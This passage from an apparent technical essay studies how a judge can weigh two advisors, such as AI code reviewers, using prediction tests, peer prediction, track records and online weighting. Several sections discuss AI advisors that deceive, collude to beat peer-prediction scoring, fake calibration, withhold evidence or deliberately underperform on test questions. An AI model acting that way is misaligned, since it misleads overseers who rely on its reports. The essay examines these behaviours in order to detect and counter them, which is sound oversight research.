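The judge can also show each advisor the other's report and ask for a new estimate. The code-only reviewer sees the other's estimate of 0.7. It knows that the other reviewer has also read the code, so 0.7 already accounts for everything the code-only reviewer knows, and it should adopt that number. In symbols, P(fault | *s*, the other reports *r*) = *r*. The reviewer with the logs sees 0.2, which it could have worked out beforehand, so it stays at 0.7. The less-informed advisor is therefore the one who changes its estimate, and both end at the right answer.

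If the two had instead run separate tests with independent errors, starting from even odds, both should move, to about 0.37. (Whether language models actually revise their answers like this is an empirical question.)

### When an advisor is wrong about its rank

Both tests assume that the advisors are honest, share a prior, and know which of them has seen more. The last assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which usually can't see each other's context windows.

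Suppose the code-only reviewer wrongly thinks that the other reviewer has read only the release notes, which it believes support 0.5. It will predict that the other's number is 0.5, and it will ignore the other's actual number, 0.7. The reviewer with the logs could make the opposite mistake and think that the code-only reviewer has seen the logs and more. It will then predict that the other's number is the same as its own, 0.7, and abandon its own number when it is told 0.2. The table gives the code-only reviewer's number first in each pair.

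| Who is wrong about its rank | Predictions | Estimates after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Code-only reviewer | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Reviewer with the logs | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

If only one reviewer is wrong, the two disagree after the exchange, so the judge at least learns that there is a problem. If both are wrong, they agree on 0.2, and the judge can't tell this from a successful exchange.

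The prediction test also picks the wrong reviewer in the last row, since only the code-only reviewer's prediction differs from its own report. But here the judge can tell that an assumption has failed, because honest advisors with nested information who know their ranks must make the same prediction, and these two predicted 0.5 and 0.7. The prediction test is therefore the safer of the two, at least with honest advisors. An advisor that wants to win could fake the right pattern in either test.

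### Predictions when the evidence is separate

When the advisors' evidence is conditionally independent, the judge needs to know the prior, and the advisors' predictions of each other's reports help to reveal it. Kong shows that an advisor's prediction is then a straight-line function of its own report. If the two advisors' evidence is also of the same quality, the same line applies to both. An advisor with uninformative evidence would report the prior and expect the other's report to average the prior, so the line passes through the point where report and prediction both equal the prior.

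Suppose again that the reports are 0.2 and 0.7, but that they come from separate tests of equal quality, that each test can give only these two results, and that the prior is even. The advisor who reports 0.2 then predicts 0.428 for the other's report, and the advisor who reports 0.7 predicts 0.548. If the judge plots prediction against report, the line through these two points rises by 0.12 as the report rises by 0.5. Report and prediction are equal at 0.5, which is the prior, and the judge can use it to compute the right answer, about 0.37. The predictions also help with the harder problem of telling which setting applies, because nested advisors would both have predicted 0.2.

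This calculation fails if the two reports are equal, since a single point doesn't determine a line. Kong shows that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.00144 for conditionally independent advisors, even with predictions. Kong also gives a rule that achieves about 0.00255, whether or not the advisors' evidence is equally good. Without predictions, the limit is 0.0225. The judge can bring the regret as close to zero as they like by asking further questions about what each advisor expects the other to expect, and so on.

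These questions don't help in the client and server example, no matter how many the judge asks. Each reviewer expects the other to report 50%, expects the other to expect 50%, and so on without end.

### Yes-or-no recommendations

Advisors often give a recommendation instead of a probability. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, study two marketing experts who each advise a company to launch a product now or to wait. Each expert also states the probability that the other will say "launch". Regret here means the lost probability of making the right decision. The table shows the smallest worst-case regret any rule can guarantee.

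| Advisors | May the judge choose at random? | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any information structure | Yes or no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent evidence, unequal quality | No | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Independent evidence, unequal quality | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent evidence, equal quality | Yes or no | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| The same, and the evidence always affects the recommendation | No | 0.172 | 0.172 |
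| The same, and the evidence always affects the recommendation | Yes | 0.172 | between 0.1667 and 0.1673 |

Predictions make a large difference in only one row. In that row, the best rule is to follow the advisor who predicted the other's recommendation more accurately. But a judge who tosses a coin when the advisors disagree guarantees 0.25, which is better than 0.333. In the fourth row, the worst case is a pair of advisors who recommend the same thing whatever they observe, so their predictions of each other reveal nothing.

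Nested advisors are a special case of the first row, and for them the same rule always works. When they disagree, the better-informed advisor's prediction was exactly right, because it knew what the other would recommend. The less-informed advisor can't have been certain that they would disagree. If it puts the chance of high demand below 1/2, the other's estimate must also average below 1/2, so there was some chance that the other would agree. Its prediction was therefore at least slightly wrong, and the judge can follow the advisor whose prediction was exactly right. The pessimistic result in the first row comes from structures like the client and server.

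### Answers that are more popular than people predict

The best-known use of second-order questions is with crowds. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while the no voters expected to be in the minority. The authors' rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. It has three steps:

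1. Ask everyone for an answer and for the share of people who will give each answer.
2. Average the predicted shares.
3. Choose the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most.

Weighting votes by confidence can't replace this, as Prelec and colleagues prove with two invented questions. In both, two thirds of people vote yes with 2/3 confidence, and one third vote no with 5/6 confidence.

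| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |

A judge who saw only votes and confidences would have to give the same answer to both questions, and would get one wrong. The questions differ in how many people would have voted yes if the other answer had been correct. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would have voted yes. Voters don't know whether it is, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 67% and 95%, and the actual yes vote is lower than all of them.

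Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain over majority voting was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Most predicted votes on the general knowledge items were close to an even split, so the rule rarely overturned the majority.

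The rule's guarantee applies to large crowds, but the rule also picks the right advisor when two nested advisors disagree, for much the same reason as in the marketing example. If the better-informed advisor says no and the other says yes, the better-informed one is certain that the other will say yes, and the other thinks a second yes is at least possible. The average prediction for yes is therefore above one half, its actual share, so the rule picks no.

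### The Bayesian truth serum

People might misreport their predictions to help their preferred answer win. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, is a payment scheme meant to prevent this. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the payment as the sum of two scores:

- The information score is log(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer), where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
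- The prediction score is the sum, over all answers, of actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means are 0.807 for yes and 0.180 for no. With natural logarithms, a no voter's information score is log(0.333/0.180), or 0.62, and a yes voter's is log(0.667/0.807), or −0.19. Their respective prediction scores are −0.01 and −0.11, so each no voter gains about 0.61 in total and each yes voter loses about 0.31. In a large population whose members share a prior, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

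Mytsyk and colleagues use this scoring rule to train a language model against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. They sample a group of responses to the same question, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer, and reward each response by its score, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. On their true-or-false questions, the share of answers the model reversed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

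A related scheme that rewards rare answers more but requires no predictions also worked. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this extra reward is what reduces sycophancy. The respondents are all copies of one model given the same prompt, so none has more information than the others. The experiment is therefore about getting a model to report what it believes.

### Experts who can predict the common mistake

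The prediction test relies on the better-informed advisor knowing what the other thinks. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, assume this about experts in general. They ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, and someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows this, but those who say Florida have no reason to expect anyone to say Maine. If two people answer Maine and Florida and each predicts that the other will say Florida, the judge should choose Maine.

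The same example shows why paying advisors for agreeing with each other is risky, since an expert could earn more by saying Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of students who grade essays. They assume that a grader judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing style 90% of the time and its length always. Two graders would then agree 58% of the time on quality, 82% on style and 100% on length, so graders paid for agreement would earn the most by looking only at length.

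Their remedy is to let graders also report what a less careful grader would say, and to pay more for information that takes more expertise or effort to get. Most of their payment schemes require the judge to know the graders' levels of expertise in advance. One scheme can estimate these levels, but only from a large number of tasks.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, turned the idea into a method that needs no such knowledge. They ask people an open question, and then ask what they think others will answer. One of their questions was how many times a circle revolves when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Of the people they asked, 134 said 3 and only 16 gave the correct answer, 4.

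The method looks for a ranking in which people predict answers ranked below their own but rarely those ranked above. It makes a table of how many people gave each combination of answer and prediction, with answers as rows and predictions as columns, and chooses the order that maximizes the sum of the squared counts above the diagonal. For the circle question, this ranks 4 first.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct by ranking | Correct by most common answer |
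|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Total | 152 | 134 | 116 |

When asked which river separates North Korea from China, 74 people gave the same wrong answer and 3 gave the right one, but the method ranked the right answer first. The ranking also fitted the data better on questions where its top answer was correct, so the judge can treat a poor fit as a sign that the top answer may be wrong.

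But experts don't always predict the mistakes others make. In a base-rate problem with the same numbers as the disease example, people who correctly answered 41% predicted the common error of 80%, but not the rarer answers of 12% and 20%, which people who answered 80% did predict. An advisor can therefore know more than another and still fail the prediction test, because the other's error is too unusual to predict.

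### Crowds of language models

Language models tend to have learned from similar data, whereas people in a crowd know different things. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy over asking once, across five benchmarks and at up to 25 times the cost. The conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, notes that the models often make the same mistakes. Second-order questions work by finding a minority that knows better, so they can't correct mistakes that the models share.

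The surprisingly popular rule can even do harm. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider four models, two that are always right and two that guess between two options. They use many earlier questions to estimate how well each model's answer predicts the others', rather than asking the models for predictions. When both guessers pick the wrong option, the vote is tied. The rule then selects the wrong answer, because the two accurate models always agree and their agreement therefore counts as unsurprising.

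Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the correction, computing the expected votes as if each model had given an answer other than the one it gave. They prove that, on average, this gives the correct answer a larger lead than majority voting does, and that the original rule gives it a smaller lead. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent.

In a simulation with two options and models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time, majority voting 85.1% and the reversed rule 90.5%. The gains with real models were smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four models scored 89.3% by majority vote and 90.0% by the reversed rule. The best single model scored 91.0%, so a judge who knew which model was best would have done better by following it.

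### Peer prediction with a weak model as the predictor

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, don't ask the advisors for predictions either. A separate and usually much weaker model, the predictor, estimates how likely advisor B's answer is, first without seeing advisor A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

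added up over all the other advisors. If reading A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. The idea is that a true and informative answer helps to predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who understands a problem can often see where others will slip.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares a prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any advisor a higher reward. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, as long as the pools of advisors and predictors are large and varied enough.

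When there are only two advisors, the score can separate them only because real predictors are imperfect. By Bayes' rule, A's answer raises the log-probability of B's answer exactly as much as B's answer raises that of A's, so a predictor with consistent probabilities would give both advisors the same score for predicting each other, even if one had seen far more. The score is therefore a much less direct guide than the prediction test to which advisor is better informed.

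In the experiments, models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters answered 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the 405-billion model tended to score higher than the 70-billion one, which tended to score higher than the 8-billion one. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly worked less well.

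Most surprisingly, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the advisors became larger relative to the predictor. The method still worked with advisors more than 100 times the predictor's size, while direct grading did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a predictor that can't solve the problem alone depends more on the answers it is given, which increases both the benefit of honest answers and the harm from deceptive ones.

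The trend is uneven, though. The table shows how often an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy of the same model.

| Predictor | Advisors | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53.1% |
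| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.6% |

The last row, where the predictor is larger than the advisors, has one of the highest rates. In a separate comparison, a 7-billion-parameter predictor's scores were negatively correlated with whether answers were correct (−0.16), while a half-billion-parameter predictor's scores had a weak positive correlation (0.19). A judge would have to test predictors on questions with known answers before trusting one.

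How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

The proofs also cover only an advisor that deceives alone. With four advisors and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two advisors were deceptive. A smaller predictor was more resistant to this, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

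## Can a track record show which advisor knows more?

The limit of 0.0225 applies to a judge who hears from the advisors only once. A judge who has consulted the same two advisors many times can usually tell from their past reports which one knows more, provided the same advisor was better informed throughout. The judge can compare the advisors' losses on questions with known outcomes or, if no outcomes are known, how widely each advisor's reports vary.

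### Comparing losses on resolved questions

Suppose the two reviewers have assessed many releases, and the team later found out which ones had a fault. For each release, the judge subtracts one reviewer's squared loss from the other's. In the running example there are only three possible results:

| What the logs did | Probability | Loss, code only | Loss, code and logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
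| Confirmed the code's verdict with certainty | 0.714 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Moved the estimate to the other side of 1/2, rightly | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Moved the estimate to the other side of 1/2, wrongly | 0.086 | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

The average difference is 0.10, which is the gap between the expected losses of 0.16 and 0.06. The variance is

0.714 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.55² + 0.086 × 0.45² − 0.10² ≈ 0.069,

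so the standard deviation is about 0.263. Over *n* releases, the standard error of the average difference is 0.263/√*n*. For the expected difference to be two standard errors from zero, the judge needs

*n* = (2 × 0.263 / 0.10)² ≈ 28 releases.

By then the code-only reviewer has about a 2% chance of having the better record, down from about 15% after ten releases.

The number of releases needed rises quickly as the extra evidence matters less. If the code always supports 50% and the logs only move the estimate to 40% or 60%, the judge needs 384 releases. But a wrong choice then adds only 0.01 to the average loss per release.

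### Comparing reports when no outcomes are known

A calibrated advisor who reports *x* has an expected loss of *x*(1 − *x*). Averaged over all its reports, this equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance of the reports,

where μ is the overall rate of faults. The code-only reports have a variance of 0.09 and the reports based on code and logs have a variance of 0.19. Subtracting these from 0.25 gives the losses of 0.16 and 0.06. So among calibrated advisors, the one whose reports vary more is also the more accurate one, and the judge can see this without learning a single outcome.

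This comparison also needs less data, because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it. If the judge knows that half of all releases have a fault, the expected difference in spread is two standard errors from zero after only four releases. At that point, the chance of picking the wrong reviewer is below 1%.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* shows that, under nested information, knowing how often each advisor gives each report eliminates the regret. The spread of the reports also explains this result. The variance of the better-informed advisor's reports exceeds the other's by the average squared gap between their reports (here 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10), so it is always larger unless the two advisors always agree, in which case the choice doesn't matter.

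Such a record helps with conditionally independent advisors too. A calibrated advisor's reports average out to the prior, which the judge was missing. If the advisors' evidence is about a hidden risk instead of the outcome itself, the same paper proves that a worst-case regret of at least 0.0225 remains.

### Bluffing

An advisor can easily fake the spread of its reports. A code-only reviewer could round 0.2 down to 0 and 0.8 up to 1. Its reports would then have a variance of 0.25, more than the 0.19 of the reviewer with the logs, and the judge would follow the wrong reviewer. The rounding raises the code-only reviewer's loss from 0.16 to 0.20.

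Checking outcomes exposes this bluff quickly. One release in five contradicts a report given as certain, so the chance of at least one such failure within ten releases is about 90%. A code-only reviewer who rolls the seven-sided die described earlier also scores poorly against outcomes, with an expected loss of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

The judge can detect some bluffs without outcomes by checking whether the two reviewers' reports are consistent. Suppose both reviewers are calibrated and one knows everything the other knows. If the rounding reviewer is the better informed one, its reports on the releases that the other puts at 70% should average 70%, but they are all 0. If the other is better informed, it should report 0 whenever the rounding reviewer does, but it puts two in seven of those releases at 70%. The judge can conclude that at least one reviewer is miscalibrated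 or that neither knows everything the other knows, but needs outcomes to find out which.

Milder overconfidence takes longer to detect. If an advisor says 5% when the evidence supports 15%, the judge needs about 51 resolved questions on which the advisor said 5% to distinguish it from a calibrated one by the same two-standard-error rule. That is more than the 28 needed to compare the two reviewers' losses directly.

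### Tests that compare forecasters over time

A different comparison asks which advisor gave the higher probability to what actually happened. The judge multiplies the probabilities that each advisor gave to the real outcomes, then divides each product by the sum of the two. Suppose there are three releases:

| Code-only report | Report from code and logs | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome, code only | Probability given to the outcome, code and logs |
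|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | No fault | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Fault | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | Fault | 0.8 | 1 |

The products are 0.128 and 0.7, so the reviewer with the logs gets a rank of 0.7/0.828, or about 0.85. If the judge began with even odds and one of the two reviewers is reporting the right probabilities given all the evidence, this rank equals the *q* that the judge lacked in the one-shot case. After ten typical releases, the odds in favour of the reviewer with the logs are about 26 to 1.

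*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) proves that this is essentially the only method with three properties. It treats the two advisors alike. It rarely ranks a correct advisor far below the other, with at most a 1 in 19 chance that a correct advisor's rank settles below 5%. And if one advisor gives some course of events a much higher probability than the other does, the method leaves that advisor some chance, by its own forecasts, of ranking well if those events happen.

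The ranks only compare the advisors with each other. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, rain is a fair coin toss, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the first ends up with a rank near 1. Also, once an advisor gives probability 0 to something that happens, its product stays at zero. Squared loss adds a penalty of only 1 for the same mistake, so it is safer to use with advisors who tend to overstate their certainty.

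In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that a test comparing two experts' forecasts can identify the informed expert to any desired precision, without prior knowledge of the true probabilities. The test needs a fixed number of periods, not counting those when the two forecasts are close. If the forecasts are nearly always close, the judge may never learn which expert is informed, but loses little by choosing the wrong one.

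*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to several forecasters. Calibration over time proves little about a single forecaster, because someone who knows nothing can pass by randomizing forecasts in response to past outcomes, as Foster and Vohra had shown. The cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts given and checks how often the event happened in each group. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the event can't happen at both rates on those days, so at least one of them must fail if the disagreement keeps recurring.

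In the running example, when the code-only reviewer reports 0.2 and the reviewer with the logs reports 0.7, 70% of the releases have a fault. The code-only reviewer fails the test, even though it is calibrated on its own, while the reviewer with the logs passes for every pair of reports. The test can also reveal that neither advisor has seen everything. Suppose two reviewers start from even odds, run separate tests, and both report 70%. About 84.5% of those releases have a fault, so both reviewers fail. The judge should then combine their reports rather than follow one of them. Comparing losses alone would not show this.

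Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails for all but a small set of true processes. The set is small in a topological sense, which does not mean that its probability is small. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, they give no fixed limit on how long this takes.

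Comparing forecasters by likelihood still produces a winner when none of them is informed. Under a stricter version of cross-calibration, at most one ignorant forecaster can pass, again with a small set of exceptions, but a true expert sometimes fails. This version also assumes that the forecasters don't coordinate their random choices, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model.

Traders' wealth in a market provides a similar comparison. If two advisors start with equal wealth and each bets all of it in proportion to its own probabilities, their later shares of the wealth equal the ranks above. Real traders also save and spend, but *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that if all traders discount the future at the same rate, accurate predictors still prosper most and inaccurate ones are driven out.

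### Learning the weights while answering

A judge doesn't have to wait for a verdict before using the record. The exponential-weights algorithm starts with equal weights and shifts them after every outcome. If *L*ᵢ is advisor *i*'s total loss so far, its weight is

e^(−η*L*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(−η*L*ⱼ) over all advisors *j*),

where η sets how fast the judge learns. The judge's answer is the weighted average of the reports. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, the weights are exactly Kavaler and Smorodinsky's ranks.

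For squared loss, György, Linder and Lugosi (2011), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, give the guarantee that with *N* advisors and η up to 1/2, the judge's total loss never exceeds the best advisor's by more than (ln *N*)/η. The proof is short. For these values of η, e^(−η × loss) is a concave function of the answer, so on each question the judge's value is at least the weighted average of the advisors' values. Multiplying over all questions gives

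e^(−η × judge's total loss) ≥ (1/*N*) × e^(−η × any advisor's total loss),

and taking logarithms gives the bound. For two advisors and η = 1/2 it is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, no matter how many questions there are. The bound holds for every possible sequence of reports and outcomes, so the advisors need not be honest or calibrated.

A slightly different way of combining the reports allows faster learning. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives a formula that works with η up to 2. At η = 2 the judge's answer is

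1/2 + 1/4 × ln(Σ *w*ᵢe^(−2(1 − *x*ᵢ)²) / Σ *w*ᵢe^(−2*x*ᵢ²)),

where *x*ᵢ is advisor *i*'s report and *w*ᵢ its weight. For reports of 0.2 and 0.7 with equal weights, the answer is 0.46, close to the average of 0.45. The bound falls to (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, prove that no method can guarantee less.

These bounds compare the judge with the best single advisor, while regret here compares the judge with someone who saw everything. Under nested information, the two comparisons are the same if the same advisor is always better informed. The judge's total regret is then at most 0.347, however many questions there are. Average regret per question is therefore below the one-shot limit of 0.0225 after 16 or more questions, and below 0.0035 after 100. In the running example, if losses turn out as expected, the reviewer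 with the logs has 80% of the weight after 28 releases with η = 1/2, and 99.6% with η = 2.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested their version on odds from eight bookmakers for 6,473 football matches and from four for 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker at each point, even though some bookmakers did badly and the leader in football kept changing.

### When each advisor has only part of the evidence

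If no advisor has seen everything, matching the best one isn't enough. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, ask when a judge can learn to do as well as someone with all the evidence. In their model, the evidence consists of several conditionally independent pieces. Each advisor sees a fixed subset of them, and the judge doesn't know which advisor sees which pieces.

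The judge can convert each advisor's report to log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the prior. The result is the sum of the contributions from each piece of evidence that advisor saw. The right answer depends on the sum over all the pieces, so the judge has to find weights that combine the advisors' sums into the full sum, which it can do by adjusting the weights a little after each outcome. If the code and the logs were independent pieces of evidence, the correct weights would be 0 for the reviewer that saw only the code and 1 for the reviewer that saw both.

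This is possible whenever each piece's contribution can be worked out from the advisors' sums. Total regret, measured by logarithmic loss, then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so average regret per question falls towards zero. Babichenko and Garber's counterexample has an even prior and three tests for a fault, each right 75% of the time. One advisor sees tests 1 and 2, and the other sees tests 2 and 3. If test 2 disagrees with the other two, both advisors put the chance of a fault at 50%. The correct figure is 25% if only test 2 points to a fault and 75% if only test 2 points away from one, but the judge can't tell these cases apart, however long the record. If a third advisor saw only test 2, the judge could solve the problem by adding the first two advisors' sums and subtracting the third's.

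Conditions may also change over time while each advisor keeps seeing the same kinds of evidence. A judge can still learn the right weights if they know the current prior, but otherwise they may be unable to do better than always saying 50%.

### What changes with AI advisors

All the methods that use outcomes require known answers, which are often missing for the questions where a judge most needs AI advice. A record on easier questions helps only if the same advisor is also better informed on the hard ones. An advisor might also deliberately underperform on the test questions. The judge can see the spread of reports on hard questions too, but can check calibration only where outcomes are known, and an advisor that is calibrated on easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones.

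The judge's own decisions can also leave outcomes unknown. A team that holds back every release its reviewers call risky may never learn which of those releases had a fault. The exponential-weights bounds above assume that the judge learns the outcome of every question.

A more basic problem arises if the better-informed advisor changes from question to question, as can easily happen when AI agents receive different files for each task. Suppose a coin flip decides which reviewer gets the logs for each release. Both reviewers then have an expected loss of 0.11 per release and the same spread of reports, so even an endless record wouldn't distinguish them. Averaging their reports reduces the expected loss to 0.085. A judge can guard against this problem by adding the one-shot precision rule to the exponential-weights algorithm as a third advisor. The judge then does nearly as well as the best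 of the three, and the bound on excess total loss rises only from 0.347 to 0.549.

If something visible predicts which advisor has the logs, such as which team assigned the task, the judge can keep a separate record for each case, but each record needs its own 28 or so releases. György and colleagues study judges who try to match the best advisor when that advisor changes *C* times in *n* questions. For losses of this kind, the judge's unavoidable extra loss grows at least in proportion to (*C* + 1) × log *n*. That is tolerable for a few changes, but no method can keep up with a change at every question.

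A new model version is one such change. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* lists retraining as one reason the doctor in its hospital example may not know how the two advisors' evidence is related. A developer might replace a model before the judge has collected enough outcomes to rank it. The judge could shorten the wait by testing the new version on old questions with known outcomes, but only if those outcomes were not in its training data. Otherwise the new version would seem better informed than it will be on new questions.

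## What changes when the advisors want to win?

The ways of combining and comparing advisors described so far, except those that check outcomes, assume that advisors report what they believe. An advisor trained to win the judge's approval might not. It may want the judge to adopt its report, whatever that report is, in which case it has every reason to show how much it knows. Or it may want a particular answer, such as a decision to ship, and then it will sometimes do better by hiding what it knows.

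### Who can imitate whom

An advisor who knows more can always pass as one who knows less, but the opposite isn't possible once the judge asks for evidence they can check. If the judge asks for the line in the logs that records a failed test, and can look that line up, a reviewer who has seen only the code can't produce it. A reviewer who produces the line must have seen the logs, but one who doesn't may have seen them too.

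In some economic models, the messages a party can send depend on what it knows. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) studies parties with a limited ability to imitate others, so a message partly proves what its sender is. Under nested information, the better-informed advisor can send every message the other can, plus some extra ones. Only the extra messages identify it, and it can choose not to send them.

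Tests that compare only numbers give the judge less protection. The prediction test picks the reviewer who came closer to predicting the other's report. Suppose the code-only reviewer believes 0.2 but reports 0.9, and each reviewer predicts that the other will report 0.2. The prediction made by the reviewer with the logs is off by 0.7. That reviewer reports either 0 or 0.7, so the code-only reviewer's prediction is off by at most 0.5, and the judge wrongly picks the code-only reviewer every time.

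### Why asking who knows more doesn't help

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two reviewers gets the logs. Each then tells the judge whether it has read them, the judge can't check, and both want the judge to follow them. Imagine that these claims are informative at first. A reviewer with the logs says so 90% of the time, and a reviewer without them falsely claims to have them 30% of the time. If A claims to have the logs and B doesn't, the odds that A has them are

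(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.1) = 21 to 1.

A reviewer who has seen only the code and admits it has little chance of winning against a rival who claims to have the logs, but making the same claim would even the odds. If the rival makes no claim, a false claim raises the odds from even to 21 to 1. Claiming to have the logs is better in both cases, so every reviewer does it, and the claims no longer show who has them. This happens whenever reviewers with the logs make the claim more often than those without. If reviewers with the logs made it less often, nobody would make it.

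In economics, "cheap talk" means costless messages that nobody can check. Such messages can carry some information if the advisor's interests partly match the judge's. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys this research, which starts from Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model. In that model, a single expert knows the truth exactly but wants the decision-maker to act on a somewhat different value.

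For example, suppose an advisor knows the chance of a fault, the judge initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the advisor wants the judge's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The advisor can't credibly state the exact chance, because it would exaggerate if the judge believed it. It can credibly say whether the chance is above or below 0.3. The judge then estimates the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the chance is exactly 0.3, the advisor wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. With this bias, the advisor can't credibly be any more precise. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can't credibly tell the judge anything about the chance.

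Even when an advisor could convey some information, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the judge ignores the advisor and the advisor has no reason to say anything meaningful. Claims about who has the logs are a worse case. Crawford and Sobel's expert wants a higher estimate when the truth is higher, so what it wants depends on what it knows, whereas reviewers who want the judge to follow them want that whether or not they have the logs.

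### Evidence that an advisor can hide

When advisors can withhold evidence but not fake it, the classic case for listening to opposing sides comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985). As *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) summarizes the argument, any piece of evidence favours one side or the other, so if both sides have all the evidence and can easily show it, one of them will. A single interested party can be enough if the judge knows that it has the evidence, because the judge can then assume that whatever it hides is bad for its case.

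Under nested information, the first half of this argument fails because only one advisor has the extra evidence. If the logs hurt that advisor's case, the other advisor has no copy to show the judge. The second half works only if the judge knows which advisor has the logs.

Suppose the code supports 0.2, and exactly one reviewer has the logs, which support either 0 or 0.7. One reviewer wants the release to ship, the other wants to block it, and the judge knows which is which. Whoever has the logs can show them or stay silent, but can't alter them. If the reviewer who wants to ship has the logs, they show them when they support 0 and hide them when they support 0.7. The reviewer who wants to block does the opposite.

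Let *w* be the probability that the reviewer who wants to ship has the logs. If nobody shows them, the judge's best answer is

(*w* × 2/7 × 0.7) / (*w* × 2/7 + (1 − *w*) × 5/7) = 1.4*w* / (5 − 3*w*).

| Chance that the reviewer who wants to ship has the logs | Best answer when nobody shows them | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
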